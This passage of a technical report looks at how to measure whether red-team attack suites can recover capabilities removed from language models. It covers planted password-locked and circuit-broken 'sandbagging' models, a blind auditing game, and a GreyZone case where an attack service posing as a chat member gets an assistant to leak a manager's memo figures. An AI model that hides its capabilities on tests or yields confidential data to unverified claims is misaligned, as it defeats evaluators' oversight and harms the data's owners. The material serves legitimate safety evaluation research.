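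A tester can also learn a lot by watching an attack run on the original defence, without planting anything. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) introduces six automatic checks for this.

| Warning sign | How to detect it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be calculated | Use a smooth approximation |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by 10% or more across 100 tiny random changes | Average over many variations |
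| Overlooked success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later picture that wasn't one | Keep the best picture |
| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total fall in loss came in the last 10 steps | Take more or larger steps |
| Wrong target | The attack fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Failure without a limit | The attack fails even if it may change the picture completely | Use a different loss |

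Some successes went uncounted in four widely used software libraries because their standard attack returned the last picture it tried, even when an earlier one had worked.

Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences whose original evaluations had problems, and at least one sign appeared for each. No sign appeared for two models whose evaluations were sound. On k-Winners-Take-All, the defence that deliberately disrupts the gradient, the suggested fixes cut accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two signs remained after the fixes, and the attack does seem to have still been too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues had brought accuracy for this kind of defence close to zero.

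A sign that an attack has failed is harder to interpret when no better attack is available. Pintor and colleagues also examined six well-regarded defences, and against each one the attack failed on some pictures even with no limit on how much it could change them. They call all six evaluations unreliable. But most of these defences used adversarial training, which has held up better than any other approach. The sign shows that the search went wrong on some pictures, but not how much accuracy would fall if someone fixed the search.

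The absence of warning signs is even weaker evidence, because Pintor and colleagues designed their checks to catch only known problems. The checks also work only for attacks that follow a gradient, while the binarization test works for any attack. But the warning signs often show what is wrong with an attack, which a failed binarization test doesn't. A tester can use the signs to repair the attack, then plant an example to check whether the repair was enough.

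Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, grade attacks another way, by comparing each one with the best result any known attack has achieved on the same model. For each attack, they plot the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change to the input. The closer the curve is to the best known results, the higher the attack scores. Across 102 attacks, scores differed widely between versions of the same attack. One scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts.

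This method needs no changes to the defended model. However, an attack can score 100% by matching the best of a weak group of attacks. If every known attack misses the same weakness, the comparison won't reveal it, but a planted example might.

### A version for language models

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, adapted the idea to GPT-2, a small early language model. They searched the unmodified model by brute force for unusual behaviour that a prompt could definitely produce.

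For example, GPT-2 almost always follows "Barack" with "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model is likely to produce a closing bracket instead. Carlini and colleagues tried up to a million short openings before each such phrase and picked a reply that appeared about once in a million. They then tested whether two leading prompt attacks could find any opening that produced this reply.

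| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Both attacks had also mostly failed to elicit toxic language from Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid it. The test showed that the attacks were too weak for those failures to count as evidence that Vicuna's training had worked. The test may have been too difficult, since a one-in-a-million target may be harder to find than a real weakness. But the attacks missed so often, even with ten times the space, that difficulty alone is an unconvincing explanation.

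These results are from 2023, and prompt attacks have improved a great deal since. This test still appears to be the closest published equivalent of the binarization test for language models, but it has considerable limits. GPT-2 had no defence, so the test measured the attacks' general strength, not their strength against a particular safeguard. Success is also much easier to define when the goal is to make a model produce an odd word than when it is to make it explain virology. *MILE* (2024) applies mutation testing to prompts that contain worked examples, but it grades the test questions, not the attacks.

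Such checks may matter more for language models than they did for image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that outsiders will retest fewer defences because attacks on language models take so much time and computing. Nasr and colleagues later broke twelve defences, so the prediction was too pessimistic about what a determined team could do. But most developers can't count on such a team to retest their model before its release.

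Some of the warning signs also apply to fine-tuning attacks. A red team that tracks the loss and the best score during training already checks for two of them, an unfinished search and an overlooked success. It can train the treated model on the test questions and their answers as a substitute for the attack without a limit. A higher score would prove nothing about the removed capability, but if the score doesn't rise, the training isn't working.

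### Why a removed capability is harder to imitate

The binarization test depends on a small change that guarantees a weakness and leaves the defence intact. This is easy with an image classifier, because the tester replaces one simple layer and then confirms the weakness by showing the classifier a single picture. The experiments on 13 defences took about 2,500 hours in total on consumer graphics chips.

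An unlearned language model has no equivalent layer to replace. The effects of unlearning may be spread through many of its weights, so a tester who wants to plant a capability usually has to train those weights further. But ordinary fine-tuning can undo the effects of several unlearning methods. The model with the planted capability might then be easier to attack than the original, and a weak attack would pass the check.

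*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that attacks on language models have no equivalent of the limit on how much an image attack may change the picture, so the test has no natural limit to build on. Some attacks are trivial, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous text that the attacker supplies. Fine-tuning also searches over perhaps a thousand times as many numbers as an image attack and has more settings to get wrong. The tester therefore has to guarantee that an attacker could recover the planted capability within a stated budget and without being given the answer.

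The hardest part is guaranteeing that the target still has the skill the attack is meant to recover. Suppose the tester teaches a model a harmless new skill, then applies the developer's unlearning method to it. If the skill is still there, it is hidden in the way the tester needs, by the developer's own method. But the method may have erased the skill, and then no attack could recover it. The tester would be back to the problem of equivalent mutants, unable to tell a weak attack from a successful removal. If the tester instead hides the skill by a different method known to be reversible, the skill is certain to be present, but an attack that finds it may not be able to find what the developer's method left behind.

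## Planting hidden capabilities and scoring the suite

To score an attack suite, a red team needs target models that certainly still have the capability. It therefore has to hide the capability behind barriers that may differ from real unlearning, and find out separately how much the difference matters. The suite's score is the share of these targets on which it succeeds, which is analogous to a mutation score in software testing.

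### Building the test set

People outside the red team should build the planted models, or plants, so that the attackers don't know what is hidden where. The builders start from the base model of the model under evaluation and choose a harmless stand-in for the dangerous capability, such as geology for virology or ordinary programming for writing exploits. They use several kinds of barrier to hide the stand-in and make a few plants with each kind.

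The builders also have to prove that each plant still has the capability, usually with a password. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a certain string and badly otherwise, so the builders can test it with and without the string. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, accepted a plant only if the password raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on some test. The gain had to be statistically significant on 100 questions, and the password couldn't contain any hint about the task.

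Their significance test uses only the questions where the two runs disagree. Suppose the password adds 10 points by correcting 13 wrong answers and making 3 correct ones wrong. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so the plant qualifies. If the password instead corrects 20 answers and makes 10 wrong, the gain is still 10 points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time, so the plant doesn't qualify.

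The set also needs decoys, which are models that lack the capability. Without them, a red team could get a perfect score by reporting a recovery every time. Unlearning is a poor way to make a decoy, because no test can prove that it worked. The best decoy is a model that was never taught the capability and that the red team can't distinguish from a plant.

The red team then runs the suite on every model, with the settings and budget it will use on the real one, and reports which models it recovered the capability from. The builders reveal which models were which only after the red team has reported.

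$$\text{Planted-capability score} = \frac{\text{plants recovered}}{\text{plants tested}} \qquad \text{False-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{decoys reported as recovered}}{\text{decoys tested}}$$

The team has to decide beforehand how much of the capability must return. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, use the share of the gap that an attack closes:

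$$R = \frac{S_{\text{attacked}} - S_{\text{locked}}}{S_{\text{unlocked}} - S_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a plant scores 30% when locked, 80% with the password and 70% after an attack, $R$ is 0.8. Tan and colleagues count an $R$ of 0.7 or higher as a recovery.

### When the attack itself moves the goalposts

This formula assumes that the attack leaves the underlying skill unchanged, which isn't always true. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built plants that could find security flaws in code but didn't report the difficult ones. The original model, with nothing hidden, found 71% of the difficult flaws, but only 32% after 64 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated chat.

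The same fine-tuning raised a password-locked version from 1% to 31%. That closes less than half the gap to the original model's 71%, so it counts as a failure against that baseline. But the original model scored only 32% after the same attack, and by that standard the locked version recovered almost completely. The attack had removed the lock and damaged the skill, so a gentler version might well have recovered more. A red team can tell whether a barrier held or the attack did too much damage by also running each attack on an unlocked copy.

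Attacks can also raise the score of a model with little hidden capability. Finke and colleagues tested a much smaller model that found only 8% of the difficult flaws. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised that to 28%, while the password-locked model found only 14% with the same prompt. Anyone who looked only at the rise would have wrongly concluded that the smaller model was the one with a hidden capability.

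### A worked example

Suppose the builders make 20 plants, five for each of four barriers. The red team runs its full suite. It also runs one simple attack by itself, fine-tuning on ten examples with default settings. All numbers here are invented.

| Barrier | Plants | Recovered by the simple attack | Recovered by the full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Password lock | 5 | 4 | 5 |
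| Lock triggered by signs of a test | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Password lock with circuit breaking | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 17 |

The planted-capability score is 17/20, or 0.85. But the simple attack already recovers 12 of those 17, so they reveal little about the rest of the suite. Eight plants withstand the simple attack, and the full suite recovers five of them:

$$\frac{17 - 12}{20 - 12} = \frac{5}{8} \approx 0.63$$

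This second score better measures what the extra attacks add, provided the team has also tried the simple attack with the full suite's budget.

The most worrying row is circuit breaking, where the suite recovered only 2 of 5 plants. If the developer's removal method scrambles activations in a similar way, this row is more relevant than the total. Adding 20 more easy refusal-trained plants would raise the total to 37/40, or 0.93, with no change to the suite. However, five plants are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Two recoveries out of five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so the builders should make most of their plants with the barriers that matter most.

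Suppose there are also ten decoys, and the team reports a recovery on one of them. The false-alarm rate is 0.1, and the team should find out which attack caused the false alarm. If that attack taught the decoy the stand-in skill, it may have taught the skill to some of the plants too, in which case not all of the 17 recoveries are real.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this way of planting a hidden capability in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Most of their experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. Without the password, these models performed like a much weaker model. The hidden skills were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The team then tried to recover each skill without the password.

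Fine-tuning worked best. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations in one subject also unlocked others, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

Other results were weaker. Explanations of code mistakes improved quickly but never reached the level seen with the password. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, left a gap no matter how many the team used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, recovered most of the skill at coding and explaining mistakes. It did much worse on maths because the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

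These results are from 2024, and the planted capabilities were fairly easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect them against jailbreaks, and warn that they are poorly suited to grading prompt attacks.

### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, made the lock harder to bypass by adding circuit breaking. According to Finke and colleagues, the resulting models withstood prompting on a coding task but not fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues report that steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction, largely failed on them. Taylor and colleagues note that training the models not to refuse requests recovered hidden performance, but this method failed in their own experiments. They suggest that earlier researchers had used training data much closer to the test questions.

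*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) later tried a wider range of attacks on the plants from *The Elicitation Game*. The plants came from two versions of Mistral, the base model and one trained to follow instructions. The table gives their accuracy after each attack.

| Attack | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | With circuit breaking, base | With circuit breaking, instruct |
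|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the reply | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

The last attack targets attention heads, which pass information between parts of the text. It finds the heads whose links to other heads weaken when the model underperforms, then trains a few new settings for those heads only.

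Prompts worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on both plain password locks, though the 2024 results might lead a red team to expect the opposite. Writing the start of the model's reply was the best attack on the circuit-broken base model and nearly the worst on its instruction-following counterpart. A suite's score on capabilities hidden in one model may therefore not carry over even to a closely related model.

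The results also depended on chance. Across five trials on the password-locked base model, fine-tuning all the weights averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

Tan and colleagues report a real case in which a total hides a blind spot. They built 48 plants from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using four barriers and harmless science questions. Their first attack shifts the activations at a single layer towards the values they have when the model answers honestly.

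| Barrier | Plants | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer badly | 3 | 3 |
| Password lock | 15 | 12 |
| Lock triggered by signs of a test | 15 | 13 |
| Password lock with circuit breaking | 15 | 0 |

The attack recovered 28 of the 48 plants, or 58%, but that total describes none of the four barriers well. It recovered 85% of the plants behind the first three barriers and none behind the fourth. The attack also needed 40 questions that the plant had answered both honestly and dishonestly, so the 85% isn't a blind score. A red team testing a real unlearned model has no honest answers to copy.

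Their second attack replays the traces that a password leaves in the model's attention. It fully restored the performance of all 30 password-locked models, including the circuit-broken ones. Replaying the traces of a wrong password in the same format worked about as well. The models seem to have learned to unlock for anything that looks like the password, which makes them easier to unlock than a check for the exact password would be.

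### A blind test with decoys

The best template for a blind test is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team built five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging (performing worse on tests than they could). The builders chose the tests and could give any model odd habits to mislead the investigators.

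The investigators first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. They then had 80 more person-hours in which they could fine-tune the models, which they began without learning their results from the first round.

| Model | What it was | Verdict without fine-tuning | Verdict with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking exercises only | Caught | Missed |
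| Baobab | Hid nothing, but overused double negatives | False alarm | False alarm |
| Maple | Hid nothing, but sometimes switched languages | False alarm | Cleared |
| Yew | A small model padded to look bigger | False alarm | False alarm |

The investigators classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Two of the models were hiding something, and the investigators caught one of these plants in each phase. They raised false alarms on all three of the other models in the first phase and on two of them in the second. Five models are far too few for a reliable rate. The rules also rewarded confident verdicts, which may have led the investigators to overstate their suspicions.

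Prompting misled the investigators most. Cedar gained less from their prompts than some of the harmless models, and even random text sometimes raised a harmless model's score. Reading the models' answers didn't help, because Cedar's mistakes looked just like those of a weaker model. Training against refusals didn't improve any model's score. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, correctly pointed to Cedar. But Baobab's double negatives also set them off, and the investigators didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

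Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the same test recovered the full hidden performance of both plants. The investigators ran out of time before trying this method on hacking exercises, so they missed Oak. The builders confirmed afterwards that the method would have worked, but Oak should still count as a miss because the suite the team ran didn't recover it.

The size of the recovery was less reliable. The password raised Oak's score by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35. Either the password didn't bring out everything Oak could do, or the fine-tuning example taught it something. The same kind of training raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points, and it brought most models close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves it had been shown.

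Yew is the closest thing in the game to a decoy that truly lacks a capability. It was a copy of the small model the investigators had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators expected a bigger model to do better, so they read its ordinary failures as suspicious and put the chance it was sandbagging at 95%. A red team that expects to find a hidden capability could easily make the same mistake with a well-filtered model.

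### Partly unlearned models as a graded set

Builders can also know that a capability is present without using a password. They can teach a model a harmless topic, then apply the developer's own unlearning method to that topic and save copies along the way. The early copies still answer many of the questions, so they clearly have the capability, and each later copy shows less of it. In this invented example, a comparison model that was never taught the topic scores 31% after the same attacks.

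| Unlearning steps | Score before attack | Best score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 62% |
| 200 | 38% | 61% |
| 300 | 27% | 58% |
| 400 | 25% | 33% |

After 300 steps the topic looks almost gone, but the suite recovers most of it. This shows that the suite can recover knowledge hidden by this method up to at least 300 steps. After 400 steps the score is barely above the comparator's. The last 100 steps either erased the knowledge or hid it from this suite, so the red team can't count that copy as a plant unless another attack recovers the knowledge.

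A graded set uses the developer's real barrier but leaves it unclear whether some copies still have the capability, so a red team also needs password-locked plants. Che and colleagues have released checkpoints that provide a ready-made graded set, although the topic is biology rather than a harmless stand-in.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

A score also depends on who counts the recoveries. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for commercial and open-source services that attack AI agents automatically. The benchmark grades these services, rather than the agents, on 10 real applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and a home-automation system.

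Each of the benchmark's 46 scenarios specifies a rule the agent must follow, the actions the attacker may take, and the violation the attacker should try to cause. A separate program checks the application's records for that violation. For example, if the aim is to leak a customer's data, the program looks for the data in outgoing email. The benchmark stores the service's own assessment of its success separately from this check, and distinguishes crashed runs from failed attacks.

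So far, Zhou and colleagues have published only two case studies, both with a service called Promptfoo. In one, Promptfoo sent a coding agent ten messages trying to get a secret access key, but the agent never revealed it. In the other, Promptfoo posed as an ordinary member of a group chat and asked an assistant for figures from a memo meant for managers. The assistant refused at first, later accepted an unverified claim that a manager had approved the request, and disclosed the figures in the fifth round, which the records confirmed.

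Two runs are almost no evidence of how good the service is. GreyZone also can't establish whether the failed run was a miss, because nobody knows whether any attack within ten messages could have got the key. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat a negative result as a fact about the attack under the tested conditions, not as evidence that the agent is secure. Adding a few deliberately weakened applications would let testers count misses, since they would know that a successful attack exists. Red teams testing removed capabilities could in turn borrow the independent check by having the builders, rather than the attackers, score the final answers.

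### Do plants resemble what real removal leaves behind?

Software mutants turned out to be reasonable, if imperfect, stand-ins for real faults, but nobody has run a comparable study for planted capabilities. Simple plants may be too easy a test. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that researchers can sometimes detect or remove planted behaviours very easily, and suggests that such behaviours may be "shallow" in a way that real ones are not.

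A password lock has to preserve a working route to the capability for when the password appears, but unlearning doesn't, so it can damage the knowledge more thoroughly. When the lock is added also matters. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, very small models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired it later. Most unlearning also happens after the main training, so this difference matters less for unlearned models than for capabilities that became hidden in some other way.

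Older unlearning methods were also shallow. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed, much as fine-tuning on one demonstration unlocks a password-locked model. Simple planted capabilities may therefore be fair stand-ins for capabilities suppressed by methods like RMU. Newer unlearning methods withstand much stronger attacks, so success against simple locks is little evidence that a suite would work on them.

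Finke and colleagues trained models with hidden capabilities to withstand several elicitation methods. Their strongest model reported none of the difficult flaws under any prompt attack they tried, and at most 8% under the fine-tuning attacks. Its private reasoning still named the flaws about as often as the original model's did, which proved without a password that the skill was there. When fine-tuned for longer on unrelated chat, it still withheld most of the flaws after 384 steps, but not after 512. Testing a suite on this model would therefore reveal whether the suite's fine-tuning runs are too short.

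Such a plant may be harder to recover than anything real unlearning leaves behind, and whether that is a problem depends on what the plant is for. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case test models, which should be at least as hard as the real problem, from constructed ones, which should behave like it. A suite that recovers worst-case plants passes a demanding test, but one that fails may still be good enough for ordinary unlearning. The post lists password-locked models as worst-case, but a lock that opens after one demonstration is too weak to count.

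Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that alignment research needs more natural test models. Finke and colleagues mention one candidate, language models whose developers censored certain topics. These models withhold real knowledge that nobody planted for a test.

A red team can also measure the resemblance directly by comparing how well its attacks recover planted capabilities and unlearned capabilities that others have already recovered. If fine-tuning on unrelated text recovers nearly all of the planted capabilities but few of the unlearned ones, the planted ones are too easy to recover and the suite's score is too high.

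### What counts as an equivalent mutant?

If the builders destroy a capability while trying to hide it, the resulting plant is the counterpart of an equivalent mutant. The password check catches this, because typing the password won't bring back a destroyed capability.

A planted capability may be locked behind a long random password that an attacker can't guess, and perhaps no other attack within the stated budget would unlock it. If so, the capability counts as gone for everyone who lacks the password, and it would be unfair to score the suite's failure to find it as a miss.

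Nobody can prove that no other attack would work, so the builders need a practical rule. They could ask people who know exactly how each plant works to attack the ones that the suite missed, using the same budget. In the worked example, suppose they recover two of the three missed plants, which confirms that those two are real misses. The third is unresolved, so the score is 17/20 (0.85) if it counts as a miss and 17/19 (0.89) if it is excluded.

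The team should report both figures. If it quietly dropped every plant that resisted all known attacks, as mutation researchers do with undetected mutants, it would remove exactly the cases that a better attack might later recover.

### Does tuning the suite on the plants spoil the score?

After the first run, the red team should find out why it missed three plants, because repairing the suite is one of the main reasons to have plants. But it can't then use the old plants to score the repaired suite fairly. For example, Tan and colleagues introduced their second attack because their first had failed on circuit-broken locks, and the second relies on those locks having a password. Its perfect record is useful to anyone facing such a lock, but it doesn't show that the attack would work on unlearned models, which don't have passwords.

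The usual remedy is to keep some planted capabilities sealed until the suite is final. These should include barriers that the practice set lacks, since new copies of familiar barriers would mostly test whether the team remembers its own repairs. If the repaired suite recovers 19 of the 20 old plants but only 6 of 10 sealed ones, the fair estimate of its recovery rate is 0.6. The gap suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the practice set.

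A sealed set also loses its value once the team has seen detailed results, so the builders need a new one for each round of repairs. Public plants have this weakness from the start. Finke and colleagues released their models, data and code, which are good for practice, but a developer or red team reporting a score on them should disclose whether it had worked with them before.

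## Turning a clean result into a degree of confidence

Suppose a suite recovers 19 of 20 sealed plants, then finds nothing on the model the developer wants to release. The suite's estimated chance of finding a capability that is present is 95%. The probability that the capability is gone need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely the removal was to work in the first place.

### The calculation

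Suppose that 800 of 1,000 treated models still have the capability. A suite with a detection power of 0.95 recovers it from 760 of those 800 and misses it in 40. It also finds nothing in the 200 models that lost the capability. That makes 240 clean results, and 40 of them (17%) are wrong.

In general, if $p$ is the probability before the attacks that the capability remains, and $s$ is the suite's detection power, then

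$$P(\text{remains} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + 1 - p}$$

| Probability before the attacks | Power 0.6 | Power 0.95 | Power 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 1% | 0.2% |

The formula assumes that the suite never raises a false alarm, but a false-alarm rate of 10% would only increase the 17% to 18%.

The starting probability of 0.8 is about the share of image defences in the 2018 study that failed at least partly under tailored attacks, even though their developers had believed in them too. It should be lower for data filtering. Both figures are judgements, but readers who disagree with them can still use the suite's result, because a clean run multiplies their own starting odds that the capability remains by $1-s$. With a power of 0.95, odds of 4 to 1 become 0.2 to 1, which is the same 17%.

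Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that high final confidence may depend little on the evidence. A developer who starts with a 0.2 probability that the capability remains, and gets a clean result from a suite with a power of 0.6, can report 91% confidence that it is gone, but was already 80% confident before running the suite. It is more honest to publish the starting probability and the power alongside the result.

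### The power is only an estimate

A perfect score on 20 plants shows only that a suite's power is at least 0.86 at 95% confidence, because a suite with a power of 0.86 would recover all 20 about 5% of the time. If the starting probability that the capability remains is 0.8, a clean result from a suite with that power lowers it to 36%. To support a power of at least 0.95 at the same confidence, the suite would have to recover 59 plants without a miss, and for 0.99 it would need 299.

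The 36% is a pessimistic figure, though, because it treats the worst plausible power as the true one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that feeding such limits into further calculations can backfire, and recommends using the whole range of plausible values. If the team considers every power between 0 and 1 equally likely before it tests the plants, then after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts its average estimate is

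$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} = \frac{21}{22} \approx 0.955$$

This leaves a 15% chance that the capability remains, which is a better estimate than 36%. The 36% figure shows how far off the estimate could be with so few plants.

Both figures assume that the plants resemble what the developer's method leaves behind. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they don't, in which case the suite's power is only 0.2. The 15% then becomes 33%. Even a perfect score on 1,000 plants would lower it only to 24%, because more plants of the same kinds don't reduce that doubt. Once a team has a few dozen plants, it will usually learn more by checking how closely they resemble real unlearning than by building more.

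### How testers estimate what they missed

Software testers and doctors have long needed to say something about failures they haven't seen. Their simplest tool is the rule of three. If $n$ trials all go well, the highest failure rate $q$ that the result allows at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three, for use with more than 30 trials, to surgeons reporting keyhole operations without complications. If 600 requests drawn at random from ordinary use of a language model produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be 0.5%, or 5,000 dangerous answers per million requests.

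Harlan Mills proposed error seeding in 1972. One person hides known faults in a program and others test it. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the formula: with $S$ seeded faults, of which the testers find $s_f$, and $n$ real faults found, the estimated total of real faults is

$$N = \frac{S\,n}{s_f}$$

If the testers find 8 of 10 seeds (faults planted on purpose) and 12 real faults, the program probably had about 12 / 0.8 = 15 real faults, so about three remain. This formula is useless for a clean result, however, because when the testers find no real faults, the estimate is zero whether they found all ten seeds or only one.

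For that situation Pfleeger gives a separate confidence level, $S/(S+1)$, provided the testers find all $S$ seeds. Finding ten out of ten gives 91%, and reaching 98% takes 49 seeds. The formula works because a single real fault, if it were as easy to find as the seeds, would turn up last out of eleven only one time in eleven. The 91% is therefore a detection power, the probability that the search would have found the fault if it existed, and not the probability that the program has no faults, as Pfleeger interprets it. If the, starting probability that the fault exists were 0.8, there would still be a 27% chance that it is there after a clean result.

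The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) calls the assumptions behind fault seeding "troubling", since nobody knows whether the seeded faults resemble the real ones. It still describes an estimate with known weaknesses as better than a guess, and suggests making several estimates by different methods.

A third approach comes from fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs and tries them on the software. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest. If many species in the sample have turned up only once, the forest probably holds many more that nobody has caught. The Good-Turing estimate puts the chance that the next input shows new behaviour at

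$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of inputs. If 10,000 inputs produce four behaviours that appear only once, the estimate is 0.04%. When no input has caused an error so far, an error would count as new behaviour, so 0.04% is also the most that the estimate allows for the chance that the next input causes one.

### Attackers don't sample at random

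O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. The Good-Turing estimate needs something similar, because it predicts what the same tester would find by continuing in the same way. Seeding needs the real faults to be as easy to find as the seeds. An attacker satisfies none of these assumptions. If one prompt in ten million brings the capability back, a red team that draws a million prompts at random has a 90% chance of missing the capability and could truthfully report a rate below three in a million. An attacker who searches for such a prompt may still find one.

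Some fuzzers also search, building new inputs from earlier ones that produced interesting behavior. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran one of these on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs. That is encouraging for a team deciding when to stop a particular prompt search. But the experiment tested only predictions of the same fuzzer's later results, so it can't show what a different attacker would find, let alone one using a method that nobody has invented yet.

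The formula for a clean result has the same limit, because its $s$ is measured by running today's suite on today's plants. The 17% therefore applies only to attackers at the time of the test.

### How much can testing show?

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked through the limits of testing for software in aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. Some aircraft systems must suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, judged by someone with no other knowledge of it. The chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

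$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the program fails within the next 1,000. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure require a billion hours of failure-free testing first, or about 114,000 years.

Debugging has the same limit. In one command and control system, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

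Applied to attacks, the formula suggests that after 1,000 hours of computing without a successful attack, a red team should expect an attacker with ten times that budget to succeed about 90% of the time. That is too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that every program eventually fails, whereas a removed capability may be absent. Looking back at their paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that evidence of good engineering supports a claim that a program is free of faults, which is different from a claim that it rarely fails. The $1-p$ in the formula for a clean result is the first kind of claim, applied to whether the capability is absent.

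They also noted that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether testers could trust the equipment that ran the tests and the rule that judged the results. Red teams that use AI agents to run thousands of attacks have the same problem, since a successful attack can be scored as a failure.

Their main lesson for red teams is that a tester who wants to claim far more than the test alone could show has to start with strong beliefs about how likely the capability is to be gone. Those beliefs need a scientific basis, which more attacks can't supply.

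### Evidence other than more attacks

A second red team helps most when it misses different things from the first. Suppose the starting probability is 0.8, and two teams, each with a power of 0.8, both find nothing.

| How the teams' misses relate | Chance that both miss | Chance that the capability remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 4% | 14% |
| Half of the cases are hard for both | 8% | 24% |
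| Identical | 20% | 44% |

In the middle row, each team always succeeds on the easy half and succeeds 60% of the time on the hard half. The teams share no methods and never talk to each other, but they fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because the same cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini used this argument to explain why separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs.

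The plants can show how much two teams overlap. If each team misses 4 of the same 20 plants and their misses are unrelated, they should have about one miss in common. Three or four in common would suggest a shared blind spot. A method the developer has never seen is especially valuable. The UK AI Security Institute's private attack, for example, beat fine-tuning on five models. Barrett and colleagues want safety cases to involve outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. Their mathematics supports this, because additional evidence counts most when the earlier evidence made it hard to predict.

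A convincing explanation of why the removal should have worked lowers $p$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. If it lowers the starting probability from 0.8 to 0.3, a clean result from a suite with a power of 0.95 leaves a 2% chance that the capability remains. Reaching 2% from a starting probability of 0.8 would require a suite with a power of about 0.995, and showing that the suite has that power would take nearly 600 plants without a miss. A good explanation can therefore do more to justify confidence than any set of plants a developer is likely to build. The explanation has to give a specific reason to think the capability is gone, such as that the model never read the material. Saying that the training pushed the model's activations in a random direction gives no such reason.

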